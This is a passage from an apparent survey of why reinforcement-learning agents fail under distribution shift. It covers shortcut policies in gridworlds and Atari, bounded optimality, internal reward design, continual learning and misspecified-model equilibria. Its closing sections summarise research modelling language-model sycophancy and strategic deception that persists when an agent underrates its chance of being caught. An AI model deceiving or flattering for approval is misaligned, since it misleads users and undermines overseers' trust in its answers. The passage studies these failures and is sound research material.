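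If the problem is that the agent overwrites what it learned earlier, keeping old experience should help. Suau and colleagues tested this with deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn from a store of past steps, including those taken under earlier policies. With 100,000 stored steps, DQN still performed optimally in all three test environments. With only 10,000, the store soon contained little except the latest routes, and performance on the ice fell. Random actions also helped on the ice. DQN with the small store coped if it kept acting at random 10% of the time, and PPO coped if the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Random actions didn't solve the problem in Key2Door.

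### Whether advantage estimates can prevent the habit

PPO trains on advantages. An action's advantage is its Q-value, the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. A simpler method would train on the Q-value alone. With unlimited data, both methods give the same average update, and the usual reason for subtracting the state's value is to make the updates less noisy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that with limited data the subtraction also makes policy confounding less likely.

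The argument rests on rewriting the advantage as

A = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃).

Here P is the probability that the agent is in this exact state and takes this action, given only the information it uses. Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other state-action pairs that fit the same information. The update shrinks as 1 − P does, so it is small for very common pairs and nearly full size for rare ones.

Suau calculates the advantage of stepping right in the cell next to the door in Key2Door, for an agent that uses only its location. Stepping right with the key opens the door and has a Q-value of 1. Under a random policy, the agent has the key 83.2% of the times it is in this cell and steps right half the time, so the probability P that it has the key and steps right is 0.416. The advantage of stepping right with the key is then 0.305. Under a policy that picks the best action 90% of the time, the agent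 almost always has the key, and this advantage falls to 0.006. Stepping right without the key has a Q-value of 0 under both policies, but its advantage falls from −0.695 to −0.994.

Training on Q-values would keep reinforcing "go right in this cell" at full strength whenever the agent had the key, and wouldn't change the policy when the agent made the same move without a key. Training on advantages instead changes the policy only a little after a routine success and a lot after a rare mistake.

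In experiments with PPO and a simpler method called REINFORCE, agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of the three environments, but PPO agents trained on Q-values did badly in the test versions.

The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* failed even though they used advantages, and Suau suggests that normalisation was responsible. Most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the difference in scale between routine and rare events. In Key2Door, agents did badly in the test version with normalisation and well without it.

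The formula applies only if the Q-values distinguish between states that the policy treats as the same. Returns from actual episodes do this, but a network that also ignored the key would not. Suau used the same three environments, which were built to expose the problem, so he draws no conclusion about more complex ones. He also doesn't claim that advantages guarantee a correct representation. The experiments don't establish why training on advantages helped. In the T-Maze, the agent trained on advantages kept taking several routes, so it still needed the signal. It may have kept using the signal for that reason, and not because rare mistakes counted for more.

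### Failing at an easier game

Failure on an easier task is stronger evidence of a shortcut than failure on a harder one. If an agent does worse at Pong after its opponent gets faster, it may have been following the ball all along but been unable to handle the harder game. Difficulty can't explain why an agent does worse when its opponent stands still. An agent that followed the ball should do at least as well as before, so this one must have been relying on something else.

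In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 17 Atari games. They altered the games' memory to create 32 variations, most of which made the game easier or changed only its appearance. They tested six algorithms: DQN, three methods that build on it (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA collects experience on many machines at once and had a more complex network in this study. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and couldn't learn during the test.

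To check that the changes really were simplifications, the researchers also recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes, and finally played one variation of it for 15 minutes. The study covered 15 games. These are some of the average scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
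|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
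| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every algorithm did much worse overall on the variations. IMPALA coped best, and its average across them stayed above that of expert human players, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. People improved in 13 of those 15 games. They did not improve in Ms. Pac-Man or Bank Heist, but neither variation is a clear simplification. The Bank Heist variation added police cars that chase the player.

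The researchers also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the full image. One version of PPO saw only plain masks showing where the objects were. Its Boxing score stayed at 96 when the player turned red, and its Pong score fell only from 19 to 12 when the opponent stood still. But its Kangaroo score fell from 8,425 to 0 when the enemies were removed. Agents called SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on properties of the objects, lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. Seeing objects thus keeps an agent from relying on colour, but the agent can still rely on how the objects usually behave.

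The comparison is less favourable to people than the title suggests. They could learn during their 15 minutes with the changed game, and they played it last, after the most practice. They also started with low scores in many games, which left more room for improvement. In the changed Pong they still lost by 12 points, not much better than PPO, which lost by 15, and in the changed Space Invaders PPO scored four times as much as they did. But the argument about shortcuts requires only that the changes don't make the games harder for someone who plays as intended, and the study supports this for most of the games.

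A change can also make a game easier for people but harder for a learning algorithm. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO directly on Kangaroo without enemies and Donkey Kong without barrels, it scored 0 on those too. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. PPO had probably never learned to reach the joey, so a score of 0 without monkeys doesn't show that it had a shortcut for climbing. Pong is better evidence of a shortcut, because PPO could learn the changed version when it trained on it. So is Ms. Pac-Man, where PPO scored 2,228 on a changed maze after training on it, but 456 after training on the original.

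The results in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, don't suggest that the agents shared any one rule. With all the cars stopped, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA 35. In another variation, with the cars stopped at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. The goal in both variations was to cross the road, so it is hard to explain this reversal by saying that either agent had learned a different goal.

### Shortcuts in choosing actions and shortcuts in goals

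Delfosse and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for both the Pong agent and the CoinRun agent. This suggests a reply to the whole shortcut explanation, which is that a shortcut can itself be a proxy goal. The Pong agent's goal could be to keep its paddle level with the opponent's, and it would be pursuing that goal competently even when it missed the ball. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't rule out this description just because the rule is simple.

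Shortcuts and goals can overlap, as the reply says, but the reply does not distinguish between two things that a misleading feature can replace. In a shortcut policy, the feature replaces the information the agent needs to choose its actions. The Pong agent uses the opponent's paddle to decide where to move, so it misses the ball when that information is wrong. In a shortcut goal, the feature replaces the outcome the agent is meant to bring about. The mouse in Langosco and colleagues' maze, for example, reached the top right corner instead of the cheese.

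One way to tell whether an agent has a shortcut goal or a shortcut policy is to disturb it and see what stays the same. An agent with a shortcut goal should keep reaching the same outcome, changing its actions as needed. An agent with a shortcut policy should keep responding to the same feature, even when this leads to different outcomes.

The T-Maze shows why a single test may not distinguish a habit from a wrong goal. An agent that saw green and slipped on the ice goes efficiently to the purple goal, which looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. If someone then pushed it back to the upper route, it would turn round if its goal were to reach purple, but carry on to green if it relied on its location. Suau and colleagues didn't report this second push, but they found that the trained agent ignored the signal after its first move, so we should expect it to go to green. Its destination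 depends on its location, and no single goal would explain both journeys.

Agents may have learned a shortcut goal in Kangaroo. Blüml and colleagues say that agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. But we can't tell from the score of 0 whether an agent searched for the missing monkeys, wandered about or stood still. Only searching would be good evidence that it was pursuing them.

The distinction also affects what designers should fix. If the Pong agent learned to use a reliable reading of the ball's position, that might be enough, since the designers want it to return the ball. The mouse already reaches the corner it heads for, but that corner is the wrong one, so better information about the walls would only get it there faster. An agent can also have both problems, such as when it heads for the wrong place and recognises obstacles only by their colour.

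Shortcuts explain the mouse's behavior less easily than the Pong agent's. A rule such as "go up or right whenever possible" would get stuck in dead ends, so the network has to use the layout of each new maze. A large enough collection of local rules might do this without representing a destination. But the more kinds of maze the rules could handle, the closer the shortcut explanation's predictions would be to those of the claim that the mouse's goal is to reach the corner.

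## The view that agents fail because they are too small for their environment

The explanations based on goals and shortcuts both fit agents that had the resources to learn the right rule. For example, PPO agents learned to beat a motionless opponent at Pong when they trained against one, so they had the capacity for that skill. Other agents may follow a crude rule because the right one needs more memory, practice or decision-time computation than they have. The crude rule may then be the best one available to them, and the same rule that lets them do as well as they can in training makes them fail after a distribution shift.

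### The best program for a limited machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, asked what it means for a limited agent to do as well as it can. By the classical standard, a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Computing that action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. AI researchers often settled for agents that eventually find the action that was right when they started thinking. Such a chess program picks the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Having the agent first choose the best computations to run doesn't help much, because that choice also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

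Russell and Subramanian therefore judge programs instead of actions. Let L_M be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be how well the agent does when M runs program l in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is then

l\* = arg max over l in L_M of V(l, M, E).

Designers choose programs and have no direct control over actions, so this standard never demands behaviour that no program could produce.

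Suppose the agent is in cell 5 of the ten-cell corridor, the coin is equally likely to be in any other cell, and the machine can store only one move, which it repeats. "Go right" reaches the coin in 5 of the 9 cases, "go left" in 4 and "stay put" in none, so "go right" is bounded-optimal. When the coin is in cell 3, this program takes the wrong action on every step. A better action exists each time, but no program for this machine takes the right action in all nine cases. If the machine had room to store "go to the coin", we would blame the same behaviour on the agent's training.

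Limited computation can also change which behaviour is best, not just add errors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's proof that an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states.

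Bounded optimality is defined relative to a particular environment. The best program a machine can run in the training environment may do very badly in others, and the definition doesn't rank programs that do equally well in training.

### A different reward for a limited agent

Designers who can't enlarge an agent can still change what it tries to maximise. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a search for the best reward function. An agent A learns from a reward r, while its designers judge its whole history h by a separate measure F. The optimal reward function is

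r\* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

where the average covers the environments the agent may face and the histories it produces in them when it learns from r. The designers could always base r on F itself, so by their own measure the optimal reward never does worse than that. It can do better only if the agent falls short of the best possible F when it tries to maximise F directly.

In their first experiment, the agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. F was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each time running a simple learning algorithm for a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The best reward function gave 0.7 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on whether both boxes were open. It also gave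 0.2 or 0.1 for having just opened a box while hungry, although opening a box didn't count towards F.

With the best reward, the agent ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. It mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close when given the best reward based on meals alone. Some other rewards led it to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but without stopping to eat. A substitute can therefore displace the intended goal even in the environment it was meant for, if the designers set it badly. A good setting also depends on the environment. If the food lay on the floor and the boxes were empty, the agent would still earn reward for opening boxes.

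Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tied the benefit to specific limits. They placed an agent in a grid of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. After the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. In one experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see the worm only when they were in the same cell, and it didn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked.

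The best internal reward they found put a weight of only 0.147 on having just eaten. It put a weight of 0.989 on 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action that the agent hadn't taken for ten steps therefore earned about six times as much as a meal. The researchers ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials:

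| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Agent moving at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Limited agent, best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Agent that also tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The limited agent did far worse than chance when it pursued worms directly, eating fewer than two per trial on average. It probably kept returning to the place where it had last found a worm, because in its experience worms sometimes appeared there. But no worm could reappear there until the agent had eaten one somewhere else. The agent escaped this trap when it was rewarded mostly for novelty.

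In another experiment the agent could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm was never more than eight steps away. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best internal reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the choice of reward made no difference, because an agent that doesn't plan acts at random whatever its reward. At depths 8 and 9 the agent could always plan a route to the worm, so no other reward could improve on the true one. At the depths in between, the best internal reward helped a great deal, and in some cases an agent using it did at least as well as one that pursued the true reward and planned two steps further ahead.

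### A planner that sees three steps ahead

A longer corridor shows how such an aid can backfire. The corridor has 17 cells. The agent starts in cell 9, and a coin worth 1 lies eight cells to the right, in cell 17. Reaching the coin ends the episode. The agent can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Before each move, it tries every sequence of three moves in an accurate simulator and adds up the rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. It then makes the first move of the best sequence, breaking ties at random.

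From cell 9 every sequence earns 0, so the agent wanders at random until it reaches cell 14, where a sequence can get it to the coin. The random walk to cell 14 takes 110 steps on average, so the agent needs an average of 113 steps to reach a coin that is eight steps away.

Now the designers add an internal reward of 0.01 for each step that takes the agent one cell to the right. From cell 9, three steps right are worth about 0.03, more than any other sequence. The agent walks straight to the coin in eight steps.

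If the designers then move the coin to cell 1, eight cells to the left of the start, the same bonus leads the agent to the right-hand end, where it moves back and forth between cells 16 and 17 forever because every step back to the right earns another 0.01. Without the bonus, it would still find the coin in 113 steps on average. The designers might not notice this danger if they tested only small changes, because the agent can see a coin in cell 6, 7 or 8 from the start and turns left.

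A planner that searches eight moves ahead from cell 9 finds the coin in either position, so it doesn't need the bonus. The bonus doesn't mislead it either, because when the coin is on the left, going to it earns 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, while eight moves to the right would earn only 0.08 even with the bonus.

Some substitutes work better than this one after the environment changes. A reward for visiting cells that the agent hasn't visited recently could lead it to search one end of the corridor and then the other, which takes at most 24 steps wherever the coin is.

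Sorg and colleagues found a substitute reward that carried over from one environment to another. In the first, the agent's sensor couldn't distinguish two cells inside a dark room. When the agent pursued worms directly, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised it for being where its predictions had recently been wrong, so it took the long way round, and its average rose from 0.0138 worms per step to 0.0895. In the second environment, a fan blew the agent away from the worm in a way its model couldn't represent. The agent averaged 0.0335 with the true reward, 0.0806 with a reward tuned for the fan, and 0.0782 with the reward tuned for the dark room. The penalty addressed a weakness the agent had in both environments, whereas the bonus for moving right depended on where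 the coin was.

A substitute reward that suits a weak agent may mislead a stronger one in the same environment. Sorg and colleagues tested a learning agent on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line at height 0.5. The best internal reward was about h − 0.1 per step, where h is the height of the tip. It helped the agent finish sooner at all but the coarsest setting of its value estimates. But the agent didn't discount later rewards, so one skilful enough to hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would earn more by never finishing.

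### A world too big to finish learning

Javed and Sutton (2024) proposed the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *The World Is Bigger!* that an agent in such a world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution. It should instead keep updating an approximate solution to fit its recent experience.

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective for agents of this kind. The agent should maximise its long-run average reward,

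lim inf as T → ∞ of E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)/T],

subject to a limit on computation per step. (The "lim inf" takes the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, in case it never settles.) The agent's history grows without end, so an agent with a fixed budget can't consult all of it before each action and must rely on a summary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define a bounded agent by this summary. Such an agent has a finite set of internal states, a rule for updating its state after each action and observation, and a policy that chooses actions from the current state.

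Kumar and colleagues imagine an agent that predicts electricity prices and is penalized by the square of its error. Prices follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network learns both patterns and then has nothing left to learn. A small network that can hold only one pattern does best by relearning each season's pattern when that season returns, much as people relearn how to fill in their tax forms every year.

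An invented example shows why the small network's regret persists. Suppose the right predictions for the two seasons always differ by 1, and each season lasts 180 days. The small network takes nine days to replace one pattern with the other and predicts the old one until then. Its squared error is 1 on nine of every 180 days, so its regret averages 0.05 per day every year. The large network makes mistakes only while it first learns the two patterns, so its average regret falls towards 0.

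If the small network stopped learning, its best fixed prediction would lie halfway between the patterns. It would be wrong by 0.5 every day, for a daily regret of 0.25. Relearning has a fifth of that regret here, but the advantage depends on the length of the seasons. If they lasted less than 36 days, the nine days of errors in each would raise the average daily regret above 0.25, and the fixed prediction would be better.

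The regret comes from the agent's small size rather than a lasting change in the environment, since the seasons always alternate by the same rule. If tested on the first day of winter, the small network would fail at a task it had mastered a year earlier. The agent in Suau and colleagues' T-Maze also stopped using something it had learned, but it stopped because using it no longer increased its reward, and nothing suggests that its network was too small.

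An agent can fail once without lowering its score on this objective. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps gets the same long-run average as an otherwise identical agent that doesn't. By the same reasoning, an agent could fail disastrously after a single distribution shift and keep a perfect score, provided it recovered fully. Designers who care about such a failure would also need another measure.

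### An agent simulated inside its environment

For any environment of fixed size, some agent is large enough, so one could answer the electricity example by using a bigger network. Lewandowski and colleagues try to rule out this answer by putting the agent inside its environment. Their environment is one large computation that can run any algorithm and applies the same local rule everywhere, such as Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. A finite patch of such an environment can act as an agent, receiving inputs from its surroundings and sending outputs back. However large the patch is, it has a finite number of internal states, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce.

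They propose to measure how well such an agent keeps adapting by its interactivity,

K(future) − K(future | past).

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. "Future" and "past" refer to the agent's own inputs and outputs. If the agent repeats one action in an unchanging setting, its interactivity is low because its future is simple. If it chooses actions by flipping coins, its future is complex, but its interactivity is still low because its past doesn't help predict that future. High interactivity requires complex behaviour that can be predicted from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's capacity sets an upper limit on its interactivity.

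No program can compute K in general, so the paper uses prediction errors to measure interactivity instead. The agent learns to predict its own future inputs and outputs. Its interactivity is the squared error of a frozen copy of this predictor minus the squared error of the version that keeps learning, summed over the coming steps. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and its interactivity is 0. This is the main reason for the paper's result that an interactivity-seeking agent is suboptimal if it stops learning.

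The result follows almost directly from the choice of measure. It applies only to agents that try to maximise interactivity, so it doesn't show that an agent that pursues coins must keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, without proof, that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including reward-seeking behaviour.

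They also ran an experiment in which the agent observed only its own actions, so it had to adapt only to its own behavior. They compared two kinds of policy network. The deep nonlinear network applied ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0, between its layers. The deep linear network did not, so its many layers could together compute only what a single layer can. The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity, and its actions traced a changing wave. Adding layers to the linear network raised its interactivity a lot, and widening the layers raised it slightly.

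These results don't fit well with the idea that agents fail because they are too small, since the nonlinear network could represent more functions but did worse. Adding layers to a linear network doesn't increase the set of functions it can represent, but Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that it lets the network change its function faster. They think the nonlinear network may have lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. An agent can apparently fail to keep up with a changing world even when it has enough parameters.

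### Whether large networks are really too small

Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that deep networks will keep converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. If they do, the world must have regularities that let a network describe much of it far more compactly than a full record would.

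The examples used to argue that agents are too small often leave out such regularities. For instance, a network that compares the agent's position with the coin's doesn't need a table to represent "go to the coin". The invented electricity prices are even easier to compress, because the two seasons' predictions always differ by 1. A network that received the season as an input could store one pattern and add or subtract 1, without ever having to relearn anything.

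The known failures give this view some support. The CoinRun agent learned to cross 100,000 levels, which probably takes more capacity than heading for a visible coin. It seems more likely that the agent had no incentive to learn about the coin than that it lacked the capacity.

In support of this view, Kumar and colleagues cite the steady improvement of large language models with more computation, across the whole range that developers could afford. We wouldn't expect this if the smaller models already had more capacity than they needed. They add that the gains shrink when data is limited. In CoinRun, no number of extra parameters could have made up for training levels in which the coin never moved.

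An agent with a large enough network can still store too little of its experience. Suau and colleagues' DQN agents did worse on the ice when they stored fewer past steps.

### What a designer would choose and what training selects

An agent being too small for its environment doesn't imply that training will give it a proxy goal. In the optimal reward problem, designers propose many reward functions, run the agent with each, and keep the one under which it scores best on the true measure. In ordinary training, they fix one reward and the algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of it. Designers searching over rewards might well give a short-sighted, three-step planner a bonus for moving right, but this doesn't show that PPO would build such a bonus into a network trained only on coins. The planner can't change its own reward, so without the designers' help it would keep wandering.

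*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) narrowed the gap somewhat. Its method uses the agent's experience to improve its internal reward by gradient ascent during its lifetime, so designers don't have to compare thousands of complete runs. But they still have to give the agent a separate internal reward and a procedure for changing it.

Hubinger and colleagues' account of mesa-optimisers could close more of the gap, because it also describes one search inside another. If a network searches for ways to meet an objective of its own, training takes the designer's place, and an objective adapted to the network's limits could earn more reward than the intended one. The account doesn't cover networks that contain no search, and the CoinRun agent may be one of them. Another limitation is that gradient descent works by small local improvements, so it might never find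 the proxy that a designer would pick after trying thousands.

Singh and colleagues give evolution as an example of selection that did produce substitutes. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward, and children explore from soon after birth. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made such activities rewarding in themselves because they contributed to reproductive success. But evolution selects among animals by how their whole lives turn out, which is more like the designers' search over reward functions than like PPO's updates to a single policy.

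To find out whether training does the same, researchers would have to train agents of different sizes on the same correct reward and see whether the smaller ones are more likely to adopt proxies. The smaller agents might instead wander, as the three-step planner does without its bonus, or memorise a few situations. In that case, their small size would explain capability failures but not goal misgeneralisation.

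## The view that agents pursue the right reward with a wrong model of the world

An agent can pursue the reward its designers intended, choose its actions sensibly and still fail if every model of the world it can represent is wrong. Suppose an agent in the ten-cell corridor has the goal of reaching the coin, but can only represent worlds in which the coin is in cell 9 or 10. When the designers move the coin to cell 3, the agent walks right, because that is the best action in every world it can represent. An observer would see the same behaviour from an agent whose goal was to reach the right-hand end.

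An agent that is too small for its environment, as in the big world hypothesis, is likely to have a model that is wrong in this way, and so is a large agent whose designers built in a false assumption. Economists have a theory of what such agents learn, developed to explain people and firms that persist in mistakes.

### How data select the least wrong belief

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, measure how wrong a belief is by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. If an outcome y has the true probability Q(y), and the belief θ gives it the probability Q_θ(y), the divergence is

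D(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ over y of Q(y) ln[Q(y) / Q_θ(y)].

The divergence is 0 if the belief gets every probability right, and positive otherwise. For example, suppose a lever pays out 80% of the time, but an agent can only believe in rates between 30% and 60%. The divergence is about 0.19 if the agent believes the rate is 50%, and about 0.09 if it believes 60%, which is the lowest divergence it can reach.

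Bayes' rule drives the agent towards this least wrong belief. If the lever pays out on 80 of the first 100 pulls, the data favour 60% over 50% by about 25,000 to 1. With more pulls, the agent becomes more certain that the rate is 60%, which is false.

When there are several actions, the agent's policy π determines how much data it gets about each. Esponda and Pouzo therefore weight the divergences by how often the agent takes each action:

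K(π, θ) = Σ over a of π(a) D(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)).

A model is misspecified if no single θ is right about every action. The smallest possible K is then positive for any policy that tries every action. An action the policy never takes has weight 0, so the data don't constrain what the agent believes about it.

Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a seller who can charge 2 or 10. The seller sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller correctly believes that average sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5, which exclude the true values of a = 42 and b = 4.

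A seller who always charges 2 comes to believe that a is 40 and b is 3, which correctly predicts 34 sales. This belief also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller has a reason to raise the price. A seller who always charges 10 learns that this price brings in a revenue of only 20. Every belief that fits those sales predicts a revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2, so this seller has a reason to lower the price.

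The seller can settle only by mixing the two prices, charging 2 in 35 cases out of 36. The best-fitting belief is then a = 40 and b = 10/3. Under this belief, expected revenue is 66.7 at either price, so the seller has no reason to change the mixture. Esponda and Pouzo call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In general, a policy π is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given some belief that puts all its weight on values of θ that minimise K(π, θ), which are the values that best fit the data the policy generates.

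They prove that every finite game of the kind they study has at least one such equilibrium, though agents may have to randomise their actions. They also prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria, but they don't prove that it must settle down. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains, the older idea of self-confirming equilibrium requires beliefs to match the data on every action the agent takes, whereas Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that they fit the data as well as possible.

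A wrong model doesn't always lead to a wrong action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income but believes the rate is constant. Suppose the worker pays 25% of their income in tax overall, but 50% on the last pound earned. If they assume tax is a fixed share of income, they will expect to keep 75% of any extra pound and will work too much. If they assume tax rises in a straight line with income, but not necessarily from zero, they will correctly learn that they keep half of the next pound and will work the right amount. Their model is still false, and it would mislead them if a new job paid far more. An agent can likewise earn the highest possible return in training while its model is wrong about situations it hasn't yet met.

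### A poor action that confirms itself

In this example, an agent opens one of two doors on each trial. The left door has a coin behind it 60% of the time, and the right door 90% of the time. The agent wants coins, but its model assumes that exactly one door has a coin behind it, the left with probability θ and the right with probability 1 − θ.

If the agent always opens the left door, it finds a coin 60% of the time and concludes that θ is 0.6. It infers that the right door would have a coin only 40% of the time, so it keeps opening the left one. If it always opens the right door, it finds a coin 90% of the time, concludes that θ is 0.1, and keeps opening the right one. Both policies are Berk-Nash equilibria, but the first earns an average of 0.3 fewer coins per trial.

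An agent that could represent the two doors separately might also underrate the right door if it had never opened it, but a few trials would correct its estimate. They wouldn't correct the estimate of the agent with the wrong model. Suppose that agent opens the right door on 10% of trials. The best-fitting θ is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it estimates that the right door pays 45% of the time. It still prefers the left door, even though it has found a coin behind the right door nine times out of ten. It would change its preference only if it opened the right door on more than 20% of trials.

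The behaviour such an agent settles into can depend on chance. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a learner that uses Thompson sampling. The learner draws a belief at random, in proportion to the belief's current probability, and acts as if it were true. When each of two actions produces evidence that supports choosing it again, the learner can settle on either, and the paper derives the probability of each outcome. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that, in its setting, learning can only converge to equilibria that meet a stricter condition than Esponda and Pouzo's.

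If both doors pay less than half the time, always opening the same door is not an equilibrium. Suppose the left door pays 20% of the time and the right door 40%. An agent that always opens the left door concludes that the right door pays 80% of the time and switches. Once it always opens the right door, it concludes that the left door pays 60% of the time and switches back. Opening the left door on a quarter of trials and the right door on the rest is an equilibrium.

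Esponda and Pouzo later introduced Berk-Nash rationalisability to describe such cycles. An action is rationalisable if it belongs to a set in which each action is optimal given some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. Here the two doors together form such a set, though neither does alone. Rationalisability therefore covers actions an agent keeps returning to, as well as those it settles on.

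### Sycophancy as a self-confirming choice

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. Its main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A model can either agree with the user or give an honest correction. Raters approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The model acts to maximize approval, but its beliefs have the same form as those about the doors. It expects approval with probability θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it is honest, so it can't represent raters who usually approve of both.

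If the model agrees a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting belief is

θ\* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ\* exceeds 0.5. Leaving aside probabilities of exactly 0.5, this gives four cases:

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for honesty | Model with the wrong beliefs | Model with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Is honest | Is honest |
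| Above 50% | Above 50% | Can settle on either | Chooses whichever earns more approval |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Switches back and forth | Chooses whichever earns more approval |

According to this analysis, a model can settle on sycophancy even when honesty is rewarded more, for example when raters approve of 90% of honest answers and 60% of sycophantic ones. Designers can rule this out only by keeping approval below 50% for sycophantic answers and above 50% for honest ones. Xu and colleagues use the same equations for hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of sycophantic answers and accurate answers in place of honest ones.

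Their practical definition of misspecification doesn't quite fit this model. It requires some action for which every available belief has a positive divergence, but here θ = 0.6 fits the sycophantic answers perfectly and θ = 0.1 fits the honest ones. The model is misspecified only because no single θ fits both, which is the case unless p_S and p_H add up to 1. Esponda and Pouzo's definition covers this case, so the predictions still hold.

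Xu and colleagues model strategic deception differently, as a gamble. Deception earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it, while honesty always earns 10. Deception is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 90%, but the agent can't assign it a probability above 10%. However often the agent is caught, its estimate settles at 10%. It expects deception to earn 80 on average, so it keeps deceiving, even though the true average is −80.

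If the agent can only believe that the risk is above 45%, it is always honest. If its possible beliefs lie on both sides of 45% and the true risk is above 45%, honesty is an equilibrium but deception isn't. Deception is still rationalisable, because an agent that is always honest gets no data about the risk and could come to believe that it is low.

Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict what an agent can believe as well as adjust its rewards. For example, designers could build in a risk-assessment module whose probability estimates never fall below some minimum. This deliberately gives the agent a wrong model, and the right minimum depends on the stakes. If successful deception earned 1,000 instead of 100, it would be worthwhile at any risk below 90%, so a minimum of 50% would no longer prevent it.

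### What the tests on language models show

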